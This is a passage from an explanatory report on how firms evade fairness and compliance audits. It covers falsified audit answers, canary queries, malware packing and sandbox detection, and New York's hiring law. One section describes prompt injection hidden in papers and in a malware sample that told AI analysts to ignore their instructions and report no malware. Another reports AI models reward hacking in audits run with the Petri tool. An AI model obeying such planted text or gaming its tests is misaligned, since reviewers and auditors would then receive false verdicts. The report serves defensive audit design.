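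They tested it on UCI Adult, a dataset of American census records, with a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. The model gave women a positive result at only 24% of the rate for men, while the experiment's rule required at least 80%. On the audit interface, the simulated firm changed 32% of women's negative results to positive, just enough to pass. The public interface did not show a person's sex, so the auditor guessed it from first names and was right 94.2% of the time. The auditor cross-checked 127 of its 750 queries. An honest firm would have produced about seven mismatches, and the auditor would treat more than 12 as suspicious. The researchers report that this caught the firm 70% of the time. About 340 cross-checks caught it every time but made the estimate of the gap less precise.

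That 70% looks odd given their formula. If 32% of all checked answers had been false, the auditor would have counted about 43 mismatches and caught the firm almost every time. But the firm falsified only women's results, so the real share was lower, which probably explains part of the difference.

The firm's choice of which answers to change matters more. When it picked the rejected women who were closest to a positive result, as a careful firm would, it needed slightly fewer changes and the detection rate fell to 37%. In a second experiment, on the COMPAS records of American criminal defendants, the auditor caught the firm almost every time because the model was so biased that the firm had to falsify a large share of its answers.

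The names were also unusually easy to read. The census data has no names, so the researchers added them at random from the ten most popular names for girls and for boys in France. Real applicants have a much wider range of names, from many languages.

The firm must have no influence over the estimated error rate. If the lender convinces the auditor that guesses from first names are wrong 20% of the time, the auditor will treat 25 mismatches in 127 as normal. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a firm with this influence can always hide its falsification, and they want the rate to come from outside sources such as a census. The second source must not be falsified either. Uber showed officials a false version of the public app, so comparing that app with an official interface would have revealed little.

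*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers the same weakness in services that resell access to language models. The auditor sends the same prompts to the reseller and to a trusted copy of the advertised model. A reseller that normally serves a cheaper model can inspect the prompts and forward any that look like tests to the advertised model.

#### Mismatches without fraud

An honest firm can also give two different answers to the same query. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept a model, its records and its decision threshold fixed and changed only how the computer did the arithmetic. With strict 32-bit arithmetic, a small language model made the same 204,204 decisions on three processors. With a faster, less precise setting, 41 decisions changed on one Nvidia processor and 39 on another, and the two sets of changed decisions only partly overlapped.

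Larger changes came from a compressed format that companies use to run models cheaply. In this format, a bigger language model selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and the gap between men and women fell from 0.0567 to 0.0417. The tolerance was 0.05, so the verdict changed from fail to pass. Zhang and Chu do not conclude that the compressed version is fairer, because the result was too close to the tolerance for the sample to settle the question. But a single changed answer is weak evidence that a firm is lying. They propose that the auditor list the permitted settings before the test and report how the verdict varies across them. That would also stop a firm from trying several settings and presenting the most flattering one.

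The letters the lender sends to applicants are probably the best second source for checking its answers, because it cannot change a letter that an applicant already has. The auditor still has to find enough applicants willing to share their letters, and those who volunteer may not be typical.

### Knowledge that the firm does not share

An auditor without a second interface may still be able to check a firm's answers against cases with known correct outcomes. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, which assumes that an honest firm's model is reasonably accurate. A firm that changes its answers to close the gap will usually make some of them wrong, and the auditor flags the firm if its error rate rises above a limit.

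The auditor has to keep its test cases secret, because a firm that knows them and the limit can choose answers that are equal enough and accurate enough to pass. Public benchmark datasets are therefore a poor basis for this kind of audit, even though they are the easiest to get.

The researchers tested the idea on employment records from Minnesota and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs from which a model predicts attributes such as whether the person is smiling. They simulated the dishonest firm using four standard methods for making a model fairer. These methods suit the purpose because repairing a model and faking its answers involve the same mathematical problem of closing the gap with as few changes as possible. The dishonest firm applies those changes only to the audit set instead of to every customer.

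The simulated firm could hide between 10 and 20 percentage points of unfairness. When the researchers raised the number of audit cases from 100 to 5,000, the amount the firm could hide fell to zero for the smiling task. In the other three settings it stayed above zero, however many cases the auditor used. Smiling is easy to recognise, so all competent models have similar, low error rates and the auditor can set a tight limit on errors. On harder tasks honest models make more mistakes, so false answers can pass for mistakes.

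Lending is one of the harder tasks for this method. Suppose honest credit models are wrong about 10% of applicants, or 40 in an audit of 400. The lender's eight false answers would raise the count to 48 at most, and some might correct a mistake. The auditor also doesn't know the right answer for many applicants, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. The method suits tasks with clear answers, such as whether a moderation system should remove a particular post.

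### Hiding the audit set

Both of these methods look for false answers after the firm has given them. Godinot and colleagues, who cite Meta's clean-up of its Ad Library as a reason for their work, instead stop the firm from learning which answers count. They use private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for looking up an entry in someone else's database without revealing which entry. The audit has three steps:

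1. The auditor and the firm agree on a large set of candidate cases, say 2,000. The firm runs its model on all of them, stores the answers, and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest that commits it to them.
2. The auditor secretly picks 400 of the candidates at random and retrieves only those answers.
3. It computes the gap from the 400 and gives its verdict.

To request an answer, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a one at the position it wants and zeros everywhere else. The firm multiplies its table of answers by this list, which it can't read, and the auditor decrypts the result. The firm can't tell which answer it has supplied, and the auditor can check that the answer came from the table the firm committed to.

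The burden is small. A lookup took about a millisecond in the smallest table the researchers timed, which was 128 kibibytes and had room for about a million yes-or-no answers. A lookup in an eight-gibibyte table took 3.6 seconds. The firm does not have to change its model, and the auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of 400 queries.

However, the digest only stops the firm from changing its answers after committing to them. It does not show that the answers came from the model that serves customers, which would require a cryptographic proof or an attestation. A dishonest firm can still falsify the table beforehand, but only without knowing which 400 answers the auditor will read.

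To catch false answers in the table, the auditor uses canary queries, whose true answers it already knows from another source. A canary for the lender could be a past application whose decision letter the customer has shown to the auditor. If the firm alters m of n answers, the auditor has k canaries, and each has a probability q of escaping the firm's notice, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

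P = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

Godinot and colleagues assume a q of 0.8 for their illustration, but it could be far lower. If most candidates are invented applicants and the canaries are real customers, the lender can look up the names, answer truthfully for everyone it finds, and falsify its answers for the rest. The canaries stay hidden only if the other candidates are also past customers, so that the lender cannot tell which of them have talked to the auditor.

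### How much the hiding gains

In the earlier case of 400 balanced queries and an excess gap of 0.01, the firm alters two answers in an ordinary audit, so m/n is 0.005. If the auditor has five canaries, P = 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 0.005)⁵, or about 2%.

For the hidden audit set, Godinot and colleagues prove that the firm passes with probability at least 1 − δ if it alters

(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

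answers, where d is now the gap among all the candidates and N_min is the size of their smaller group. The square root is a safety margin against an unlucky sample. For a 95% chance of passing, δ is 0.05 and the margin is about 0.21. With 2,000 balanced candidates, N_min is 1,000, and the firm alters (0.01 + 0.21) × 1,000, or 220 answers before rounding the margin. That is 11% of the table, and five canaries catch it about 37% of the time.

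The rise from 2% to 37% is less reliable than it looks, because the theorem gives a number of alterations sufficient for a near-certain pass, not the minimum needed. The researchers' refinement, which accounts for the auditor reading a fifth of the table, lowers that number from 220 to 198. A standard normal approximation, with approval rates near one half, gives about 84.

A firm may also alter fewer answers and accept a higher risk of failing the audit. If it alters only ten, the gap among the candidates falls exactly to the tolerance, and the gap in the random sample is about equally likely to be above or below it. Ten out of 2,000 is the same share as two out of 400, so the canaries catch the firm no more often than before. The last column below shows how many canaries would give a two-thirds chance of detection, the chance needed for a €15 million fine to deter the lender from seeking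 a €10 million gain.

| Firm's aim | Altered answers | Caught by 5 canaries | Canaries for two-thirds detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain pass, audit set known | 2 of 400 | 2% | about 275 |
| Even odds, audit set hidden | 10 of 2,000 | 2% | about 275 |
| 95% chance, normal approximation | 84 of 2,000 | 16% | 33 |
| 95% chance, by the theorem | 220 of 2,000 | 37% | 12 |

Hiding the audit set from the firm still helps, mainly by making false answers less useful. When the firm can see the audit set, two false answers turn a certain fail into a certain pass. When it can't, ten false answers raise its chance of passing only from about 40% to about 50%.

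An honest firm would have the same 40% chance, because 400 queries cannot measure a gap to within one percentage point. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) derives the sampling error of the parity gap. With equal groups and approval rates near one half, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96/√n on either side of the estimate, where n is the total number of queries. That margin is almost ten percentage points for 400 queries, and reducing it to one point takes about 38,000.

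The 37% also depends on a generous tolerance. With a safety margin of 0.21, the firm has to push the gap among the candidates 21 points below the tolerance, which is impossible if the tolerance is only five points. A firm with a six-point gap could at most remove the whole gap. That would take 60 alterations and give it about a 74% chance of passing, with an 11% chance that five canaries would expose it. A lender that treats both groups equally would have about the same chance of passing, so an auditor who applies a five-point tolerance to 400 answers, with no allowance for sampling error, would wrongly fail about one such lender in four.

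The same difficulty affects the researchers' experiments, which used data on credit card customers, data on COMPAS defendants, and HateDay, a dataset of hate speech on Twitter. In each, a simulated firm hid half of its gap, and the auditor read half of the candidates. The hidden audit set often roughly doubled detection. With 50 canaries, it raised detection from 20% to 36% for gender among the credit card customers, but from 68% to 90% for race among the defendants.

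The firm altered twice the share of answers because it removed its whole gap, whereas against an ordinary audit it removes half. In all seven combinations of dataset and group, the safety margin was larger than the tolerance, so the firm could not reach the target that the theorem sets. The researchers instead counted the alterations that would remove the gap completely. A firm that accepted a greater risk of failing would have altered fewer answers.

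### Getting more queries

If the firm's answers are true, they already contain what the auditor needs to measure, so a larger sample is the best remedy for an imprecise audit. In a separate experiment on estimating the parity gap, Goyal and colleagues found that more queries and a larger analysis model generally improved accuracy more than access to the audited model's internals did.

One auditor would struggle to collect tens of thousands of realistic queries. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals, employers or charities each query the system with their own private records and share only four counts: for each of two groups, how many people they asked about and how many of those got a positive decision. Adding up the counts gives the same gap between the groups as one large audit. The researchers assume that the firm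 cannot tell these queries from normal traffic, because they come from many parties and use real data.

Some of those parties may secretly work for the firm. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones who invented their counts moved the estimated gap from −0.23 to within the tolerance. Biswas and colleagues spread the audit over many rounds and give less weight to any auditor whose reports do not fit its own earlier ones. This works against dishonest auditors because they have to keep adjusting their numbers to cancel out the others, while honest auditors keep drawing from the same records. In tests on two datasets with two language models, no very unfair or moderately unfair model passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the tolerance were the hardest to judge, since a small error can change the verdict. The tests assumed that the dishonest auditors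 did not coordinate, but a firm that had recruited several of them could easily arrange for them to do so.

### Small groups

All of these audits are weaker when one group is small, because the number of answers a firm must alter depends on the size of the smaller group, not on the total. If that group makes up 10% of a 400-query audit, it has 40 members, and each altered answer changes its approval rate by 0.025. One false answer can therefore hide an excess gap of 0.01, and five canaries spread over the whole audit set would catch it only about 1% of the time.

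Hiding the audit set does little to fix this. In the Twitter data, the smaller language group made up about 8% of the candidates. The firm needed 7 false answers in the ordinary audit and 26 when the audit set was hidden among the 36,450 candidates. Even with 50 canaries, the auditor caught the firm 1.5% of the time in the ordinary audit and 2.8% of the time with the hidden set.

Discrimination against small groups is hard to detect even when the firm answers honestly. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system rejects 90% of the whole population, rejecting every member of a group is statistically significant only if the group has at least 35 members. A firm that discriminates against a smaller group can therefore answer truthfully and still avoid a finding.

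The auditor can compensate by choosing cases group by group instead of from the whole population. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) proposes measuring an audit's size by its smallest group sample, so that a large total can't hide a small minority sample. The auditor also needs to allocate canaries by group. Suppose the smaller group is 10% of 2,000 candidates and the firm accepts even odds on an excess gap of 0.01. It alters two answers in that group, and five canaries spread evenly over all the candidates detect the changes about 0.4% of the time. Dividing the canaries equally between the groups raises this to about 2%, the same as in a balanced audit. Putting them all in the smaller group would backfire once the firm guessed the allocation, because it could alter 18 answers in the larger group instead.

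Even with a balanced set of canaries, the auditor must know the true decisions for enough people in the smaller group. In the lender's case, the auditor must find minority customers who have kept their letters and are willing to hand them over.

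## Hiding content from automated scanners and AI reviewers

When a tool reviews a firm's code or documents rather than its answers, the firm can disguise the damaging parts or add text meant to sway the tool. Writers of malware (malicious software) have been hiding from automated scanners for decades, and researchers have measured their evasion in far more detail than evasion of AI audits.

### Packing and sandbox detection

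The simplest scanners use signature matching, which compares a file with a list of known malware. Static analysis examines a file's structure and contents without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program and records what it does, usually in a sandbox, an isolated machine where the program can do no harm. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how security products chain such methods. A product first applies precise checks that take little computation, then passes on only the files those checks leave unresolved. Running each remaining file in a sandbox would take too long, so the product lets these files run on the user's own machine and monitors them there.

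Malware writers often evade signatures and static analysis by packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's code until it runs, so the scanner sees mostly scrambled data. Legitimate developers also pack their software to shrink the file or hinder copying, as *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) notes, so rejecting every packed file would raise many false alarms. A classifier can still learn to recognise packing instead of harmful behaviour because, according to *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026), packing is much more common among the malware in training data than among the benign programs. An audit tool trained on past cases could make the same mistake and mark down every firm that encrypts its code.

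Packing also hides malware less effectively than it seems to. The 2020 survey cites a large study in which classifiers could still distinguish packed malware from packed benign software if they had trained on similar packing tools. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) found a weaker link between packing and misclassification than one might expect.

To get past dynamic analysis, malware can check for signs of a sandbox and behave harmlessly if it finds them, much as Volkswagen's software did during emissions tests. In *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021) analysed 183,340 Windows programs with a tool that recognises 53 publicly documented techniques for hindering dynamic analysis, including sandbox checks and tricks against human analysts. They found at least one technique in 32% of the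 malware from 2016, 40% of the malware from 2020 and 8% of legitimate programs. These figures exclude undocumented techniques.

Checks for virtual machines (simulated computers, on which most sandboxes run) became less common over the same period. In 2016 and 2017 the most common technique was a check for one brand of virtual machine, but by 2020 it had dropped out of the top 20. Maffia and colleagues suggest this is because companies now run their ordinary servers on virtual machines, so malware that avoided them would lose victims. An auditor who makes test applications resemble real ones wants the same effect, which security companies got without trying.

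The four techniques that the tool flagged most often were mostly harmless. One of them checks the position of the mouse pointer, which can reveal a sandbox because nobody moves the mouse there, but legitimate programs also check it to place a menu. The researchers ran programs twice, with and without hiding the signs of analysis. For these four techniques, about 92% of the programs behaved the same both times, so the researchers left them out of their count. For checks that look for a debugger, a tool that analysts use to step through a program, only 4% behaved the same. The presence of a check is therefore weak evidence of evasion compared with a change in behaviour. An auditor who finds code that recognises the auditor's account could run a similar experiment by sending matching applications from that account and from an anonymous one.

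### Cohen's theorem

No program can decide correctly, for every other program, whether it is a virus. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, proved this for viruses in the strict sense, meaning programs that copy themselves into other programs. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that a perfect detector, D, exists.
2. Someone can then write a program, P, that runs D on P itself. P infects other files if D's verdict is "not a virus", and does nothing if the verdict is "virus".
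3. If D calls P a virus, P infects nothing, so D is wrong. If D clears P, P infects other files, so D is wrong again.

A perfect detector therefore cannot exist. Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that similar arguments apply to other kinds of malicious behaviour.

Evans also explains that this rules out little. Any detector that always gives an answer must be wrong about some programs, but it can be right about nearly all of them. It can avoid all false alarms by clearing every program, or all misses by flagging every program. A defender can also contain a suspicious program without judging it, for instance by letting it change only a temporary copy of the user's files. Cohen pointed out that a defender can detect any particular virus and an attacker can get around any particular detector, which broadly describes the scanner business since then.

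The theorem matters even less for AI audits. An auditor can refuse to certify a program that it can't analyse, whereas a scanner that blocked everything it was unsure about would soon lose its users. A typical credit-scoring model also runs a fixed series of calculations and always finishes, so nobody could build Cohen's self-contradicting program out of the model alone. The auditor's main difficulty is that there are far too many possible applicants to test the model on all of them.

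### What layers and real records add

In March 2026, AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* measured how much protection each layer of defence adds. It tested 20 consumer security products on 10,000 recent malware samples. Each product scanned the samples offline and then online, and the testers ran any samples that both scans had missed.

| Stage | Average share stopped so far | Samples still missed |
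|---|---|---|
| Scan without internet | 91.2% | 880 |
| Scan with internet | 96.8% | 320 |
| Running the samples that the scans missed | 99.79% | 21 |

On average, the last stage stopped 299 of the 320 samples that had passed the scans. The internet connection helps partly because vendors can keep some detection rules on their own servers, where malware writers cannot study them.

The products also raised between 2 and 54 false alarms on clean files. Making a tool stricter usually causes more false alarms, but a better tool can both miss less malware and raise fewer false alarms. Kaspersky's product stopped 99.97% of the malware with 2 false alarms, while Panda's stopped 99.17% with 54.

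However, the testers had stopped collecting samples about a month before the test, which gave vendors time to study them. Kaya and colleagues used a harder set, with records from real computers and malware that had got past a security company's defences at the time and infected the machines. They tested three machine-learning detectors that judge a program by its behaviour, each set to flag 1% of harmless programs. Such detectors catch about 95% of malware in sandbox tests. On the real machines they caught about 17%, or 49% when the researchers trained them on records from real machines. Further refinements raised this only to 52%.

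Part of the drop occurs because the last layer receives only the cases that earlier layers could not resolve. Adjusting for this alone cut the sandbox result from 95% to about 60%. Most of the remaining drop comes from differences between sandboxes and real machines. Malware that detects a sandbox tends to stop early and leave a very short record, which distorted both the training data and the test. The detectors had learned to treat short records as a sign of malware, but that clue disappears on real machines. Developers who tune an audit tool on staged audits could run into the same problem, and would discover it only when they used the tool on a firm's real records.

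Testing on several different machines helps to catch behavior that a single test would miss. In *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues studied 7.6 million program runs on 5.4 million real computers. The number of actions a program took varied six times as much for malware as for benign software. Not all of this variation was evasion. The Ramnit worm, for example, used one method of attack only on a vulnerable version of Windows 7 where it lacked administrator rights, so a detection rule based on that method would have missed it on most other machines. A single run was not enough to write a reliable rule, but file names collected from three machines covered 90% of runs on average, and using more than four machines added little. An auditor could similarly test the lender's model through its website, a branch and a partner's comparison site, since a firm that has prepared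 one of these for an audit may have neglected the others.

### Text planted for AI reviewers

A language model that reviews a document receives the auditor's instructions and the firm's text together, and it may follow an instruction from the firm. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports that in 2023 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information. Job applicants then began hiding instructions in their CVs to influence automated screening.

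In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were also hiding instructions in scientific papers, in case a reviewer gave the paper to a chatbot. Lin searched public preprints and found 18 papers with instructions in white or microscopic text. Most only demanded a positive review. Three contained a detailed outline for the review, with strengths to praise and only trivial weaknesses, such as small formatting problems. The true number is probably higher, because authors could plant text in the version they submit for review and remove it before publishing.

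Lin cites a 2024 experiment in which planted text raised an AI reviewer's average score from 5.34 to 7.99. The models are now old, so the size of the effect is out of date. In Lin's own test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user had explicitly asked the model for criticism.

In June 2025 the security company Check Point described a malware sample containing a message that told any AI analyst to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it found no malware. The message did not work on the OpenAI models that Check Point tried.

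Some of the scientists defended their hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin replies that a real trap would contain a neutral instruction, such as to review a different paper, whereas these instructions all favoured the author. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also rejected the excuse. In a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced, ICML called such text scientific misconduct, even though it had forbidden its reviewers to use AI, and compared the practice to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to accept one.

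In *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025), an author recalls that a major conference rejected a paper for containing a hidden prompt, although its policies did not explicitly forbid such prompts. The author realised the prompt was a problem only when the rejection cited scientific misconduct. An audit rule should therefore ban planted instructions in advance, so that a firm cannot plead ignorance.

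### Reviewing tools that are harder to sway

A reviewing tool should treat everything the firm submits as data to check, never as instructions. Telling the model to do this doesn't guarantee that it will, because it receives both data and instructions as text. The auditor can limit the damage from planted instructions by splitting the work. For example, one model reads a lender's file, answers fixed questions, such as how often the lender tests for bias, and copies out the passage that supports each answer. Ordinary software confirms that each passage is in the file. A person, or a second model that sees only the passages, then gives the verdict. A planted demand for a pass has little effect because the model that reads it doesn't give the verdict, but it could still make that model leave out a damaging passage.

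An auditor can find hidden text by comparing what a person sees with what the machine reads. Lin describes a test that extracts the text directly from a file, then turns each page into an image, recognises the words in the image, and compares the two versions. White or microscopic text appears only in the extracted version. The test will raise some false alarms, since honest files can contain invisible picture descriptions for blind readers, and text recognition makes mistakes.

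The comparison does not protect against persuasion in visible text. The lender can state that its risk management is exemplary and meets every requirement, and a model inclined to agree may accept this. Asking the model to be critical worked in Lin's test, but when Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh, its assessments matched the human experts' less closely.

An auditor that finds planted instructions should record them as a separate finding, whether or not they changed the verdict. If the firm tried to steer the review, the auditor has reason to check the rest of its file by hand. But the auditor first has to establish who planted the text. The organisers of the 2026 NeurIPS conference added hidden prompts to submitted papers to catch reviewers who used AI, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. Sara Atito,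 an AI researcher, found one in the organisers' version of her paper. The organisers had to tell reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the authors. An auditor can avoid such confusion by keeping an unaltered copy of every file the firm submits.

### Results that depend on the auditor's context

Material given to an automated auditor can change its results even if nobody has planted anything in it. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested this with Petri, a widely used tool for auditing AI models. In Petri, an auditor model invents a scenario, plays the user and simulates the computer environment to see whether the target model will misbehave. Other models then score the target from 1 to 10, where a higher score means more of the behaviour the auditor was looking for.

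The researchers paired two auditor models with two target models and ran each test 20 times. Some auditors received a real codebase to make their scenarios more realistic. Others received transcripts of the target's past performance on a related benchmark. The clearest changes were in reward hacking, which here meant using illegitimate workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks:

- With the codebase, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of models and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The other two pairs scored close to the minimum with or without it.
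- With the transcripts, the score rose for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. But most of the rise also appeared when the auditor got only the benchmark's abstract, and it vanished when the researchers described the same behaviour in different terms.

Neither resource consistently affected the other two behaviours they studied, which were obeying harmful instructions and giving in to a user who insists on a bad code change.

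It is unclear which scores are closer to the truth. The codebase made the scenarios more realistic for the two pairs whose scores fell, and Slater and colleagues suggest that the target models may cheat less in realistic settings. They suggest the codebase may also have kept the auditor from generating better tests.

They chose the materials themselves, and no firm was trying to influence the result. But an audited firm often supplies the auditor with sample code, documentation and earlier test results. A firm with its own copy of the audit tool could test different packages of background material and submit the one that gives the lowest scores, without including any false statements. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the context itself. Slater and colleagues also advise trying several auditor models before relying on one. It would also help to report how the score varies across models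 and contexts, as Zhang and Chu proposed for computer settings.

### Where the malware comparison fails

Malware writers are usually anonymous. When a scanner catches a file, its writer only has to disguise another one, so the fine F in the condition p × F > G is close to zero and the defence depends almost entirely on detection. A firm, however, puts its name on everything it submits. If the lender hides something in ten filings, and each has an independent 20% chance of discovery, the chance that the auditor discovers at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. One discovery gives the auditor a reason to reopen the other nine. The auditor can also keep old filings and scan them again when its tools improve.

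Penalties work better on people with something to lose. Many reviewers for ICML 2026 had also submitted papers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 of these reviewers had broken its rules on using AI. The conference caught reviewers by hiding prompts in every submitted paper, which would be of little use against people it could not identify.

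A firm may also have a duty to disclose. A scanner has to work with the packed file it receives, but an auditor with the right powers can demand the original code and treat a refusal as a failure. The European Commission has such powers over general-purpose models, while the lender's private auditor has only the powers its contract grants.

In other ways the auditor is worse off than a security company. A security company can observe the same program on thousands of computers, while the auditor may see one lender's model once a year. Malware is also usually easy to identify as malicious once an analyst has unpacked it, but a nine-point gap in approval rates may have a lawful explanation, and the lender can pay experts to argue for one. Scanner vendors can hide their rules on a server, but a regulator can keep only its test cases secret, because honest firms need to know the rules they must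 follow.

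## Narrowing what is inspected

An audit can be accurate about everything it examines and still wrongly pass a firm if the part of the business that breaks the rule is outside the audit's scope. Firms influence the scope when they decide whether a rule applies to them, which version of a system the auditor tests, whose data the auditor uses, and what else the auditor may see. A firm can do this without falsifying anything, and a vague rule can lead an honest firm to make the same choices as a dishonest one.

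### Does the rule apply? New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to software that helps employers screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex and race, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool. The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the city's law sets no minimum.

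New York City's AI hiring law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The original proposal covered most automated hiring tools, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

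As a result, two employers can use the same tool and only one of them needs an audit. Suppose an employer weights the tool's score at 30% and the CV and interview at 35% each. The law doesn't apply, because the score isn't the heaviest criterion. But if nearly all candidates get similar marks for CVs and interviews, the score still determines who gets the job.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a field study of the law's first months. In autumn 2023, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. After follow-up emails, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

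The researchers could not say how many of the others were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have paid for an audit and not published it. They call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers that answered the follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

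Employers have a motive not to publish their audits. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This evidence is consistent with selective publication but doesn't prove it.

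In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed a larger collection, all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This percentage isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure, since one audit contains many ratios, but employers evidently don't hide every unflattering result.

The city did little to find the missing audits. Its consumer and worker protection agency relied on complaints, although applicants rarely know whether a tool assessed them or whether the law covers it. DLA Piper reports that the state comptroller reviewed the agency's work up to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the agency. The agency had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies,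 while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. An employer that published nothing faced even less scrutiny, so its p in the condition p × F > G was close to zero.

The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Unlike a published summary, a demonstration can show how much a score counts.

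### Evasion or honest doubt?

NYSSCPA quotes Ben Fichter, whose company audits hiring software, as saying that employers often argue the law doesn't cover their tool because it "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making". This misreads the law, which also covers tools that substantially assist a decision. But an employer that repeats the argument may be following bad advice rather than trying to evade the law.

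What the firm tells other people is better evidence of intent. If an employer tells its recruiters to reject everyone who scores below 60, but tells the city that the score is one factor among many, it has misled the city. Timing can also be evidence, as it was with the Mercedes device. An employer that lowered the score's official weight just before the law took effect, but kept selecting the same people, probably changed only its description of how it uses the score.

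Avoiding a rule by giving up the conduct it regulates is not evasion. One employer in the field study said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

### The AI Act's exemptions

The EU's AI Act also lets firms make the first decision about whether its stricter rules apply. Under Article 6, a system whose use is on the high-risk list is exempt from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk because it only does a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, looks for deviations from past decisions, or prepares the ground for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Scoring someone's creditworthiness is profiling, so the lender in the earlier example can't use the exemption for its credit model. The lender could use it for a tool that checks whether applications are complete, but not if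 the tool also moves applicants who look like bad risks to the end of the queue.

A provider that claims the exemption must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and show it to the national authority on request. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires the provider to register the system in an EU database. Under Article 80, an authority that disagrees with the assessment can order the provider to comply, and can fine it if it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements. This wording distinguishes evasion from error, but it requires the authority to prove intent. The written assessment should help, because it records what the provider claimed to believe at the time. The high-risk requirements apply only from December 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how firms use the exemption.

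Article 2 adds two exclusions for research. The first covers systems that a firm develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. The second covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The lender can therefore train and compare models on old applications without meeting the Act's requirements, but it can't avoid them by calling a model a pilot while the model decides real loans. If a model scores real applicants in the background while staff ignore the result, a lender could honestly regard this as laboratory work, and a regulator could reasonably disagree.

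### Which version the auditor tests

Even when a rule clearly applies, it may not define what the auditor should test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that Local Law 144 does not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole hiring decision, or some part of it. The firm can also choose which version of the system to submit. The best-documented dispute over this concerns a public leaderboard, not a legal audit.

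Users of Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its score of 1417, which put it second. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that, according to Meta's fine print, the model on the leaderboard was an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation and differed from the released model.

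The operator said Meta should have made this clearer. Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants", and The Verge notes that the site's rules did not explicitly forbid what Meta did. The votes were genuine and the score was accurate, but the public could not get the model that earned it. Software developer Simon Willison told The Verge, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on." When the operator tested the released version, it ranked below several older models.

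A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described a more general practice in which companies could test many unreleased versions of a model anonymously on the site, see the scores, and then choose which version to release. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with both companies and had complained to the site about how it treated Cohere's models.

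Testing many versions raises the winner's score even if they are all equally good, because each score contains some luck. If the standard error of a score is s, the best of N equally good versions will on average score about

c × s

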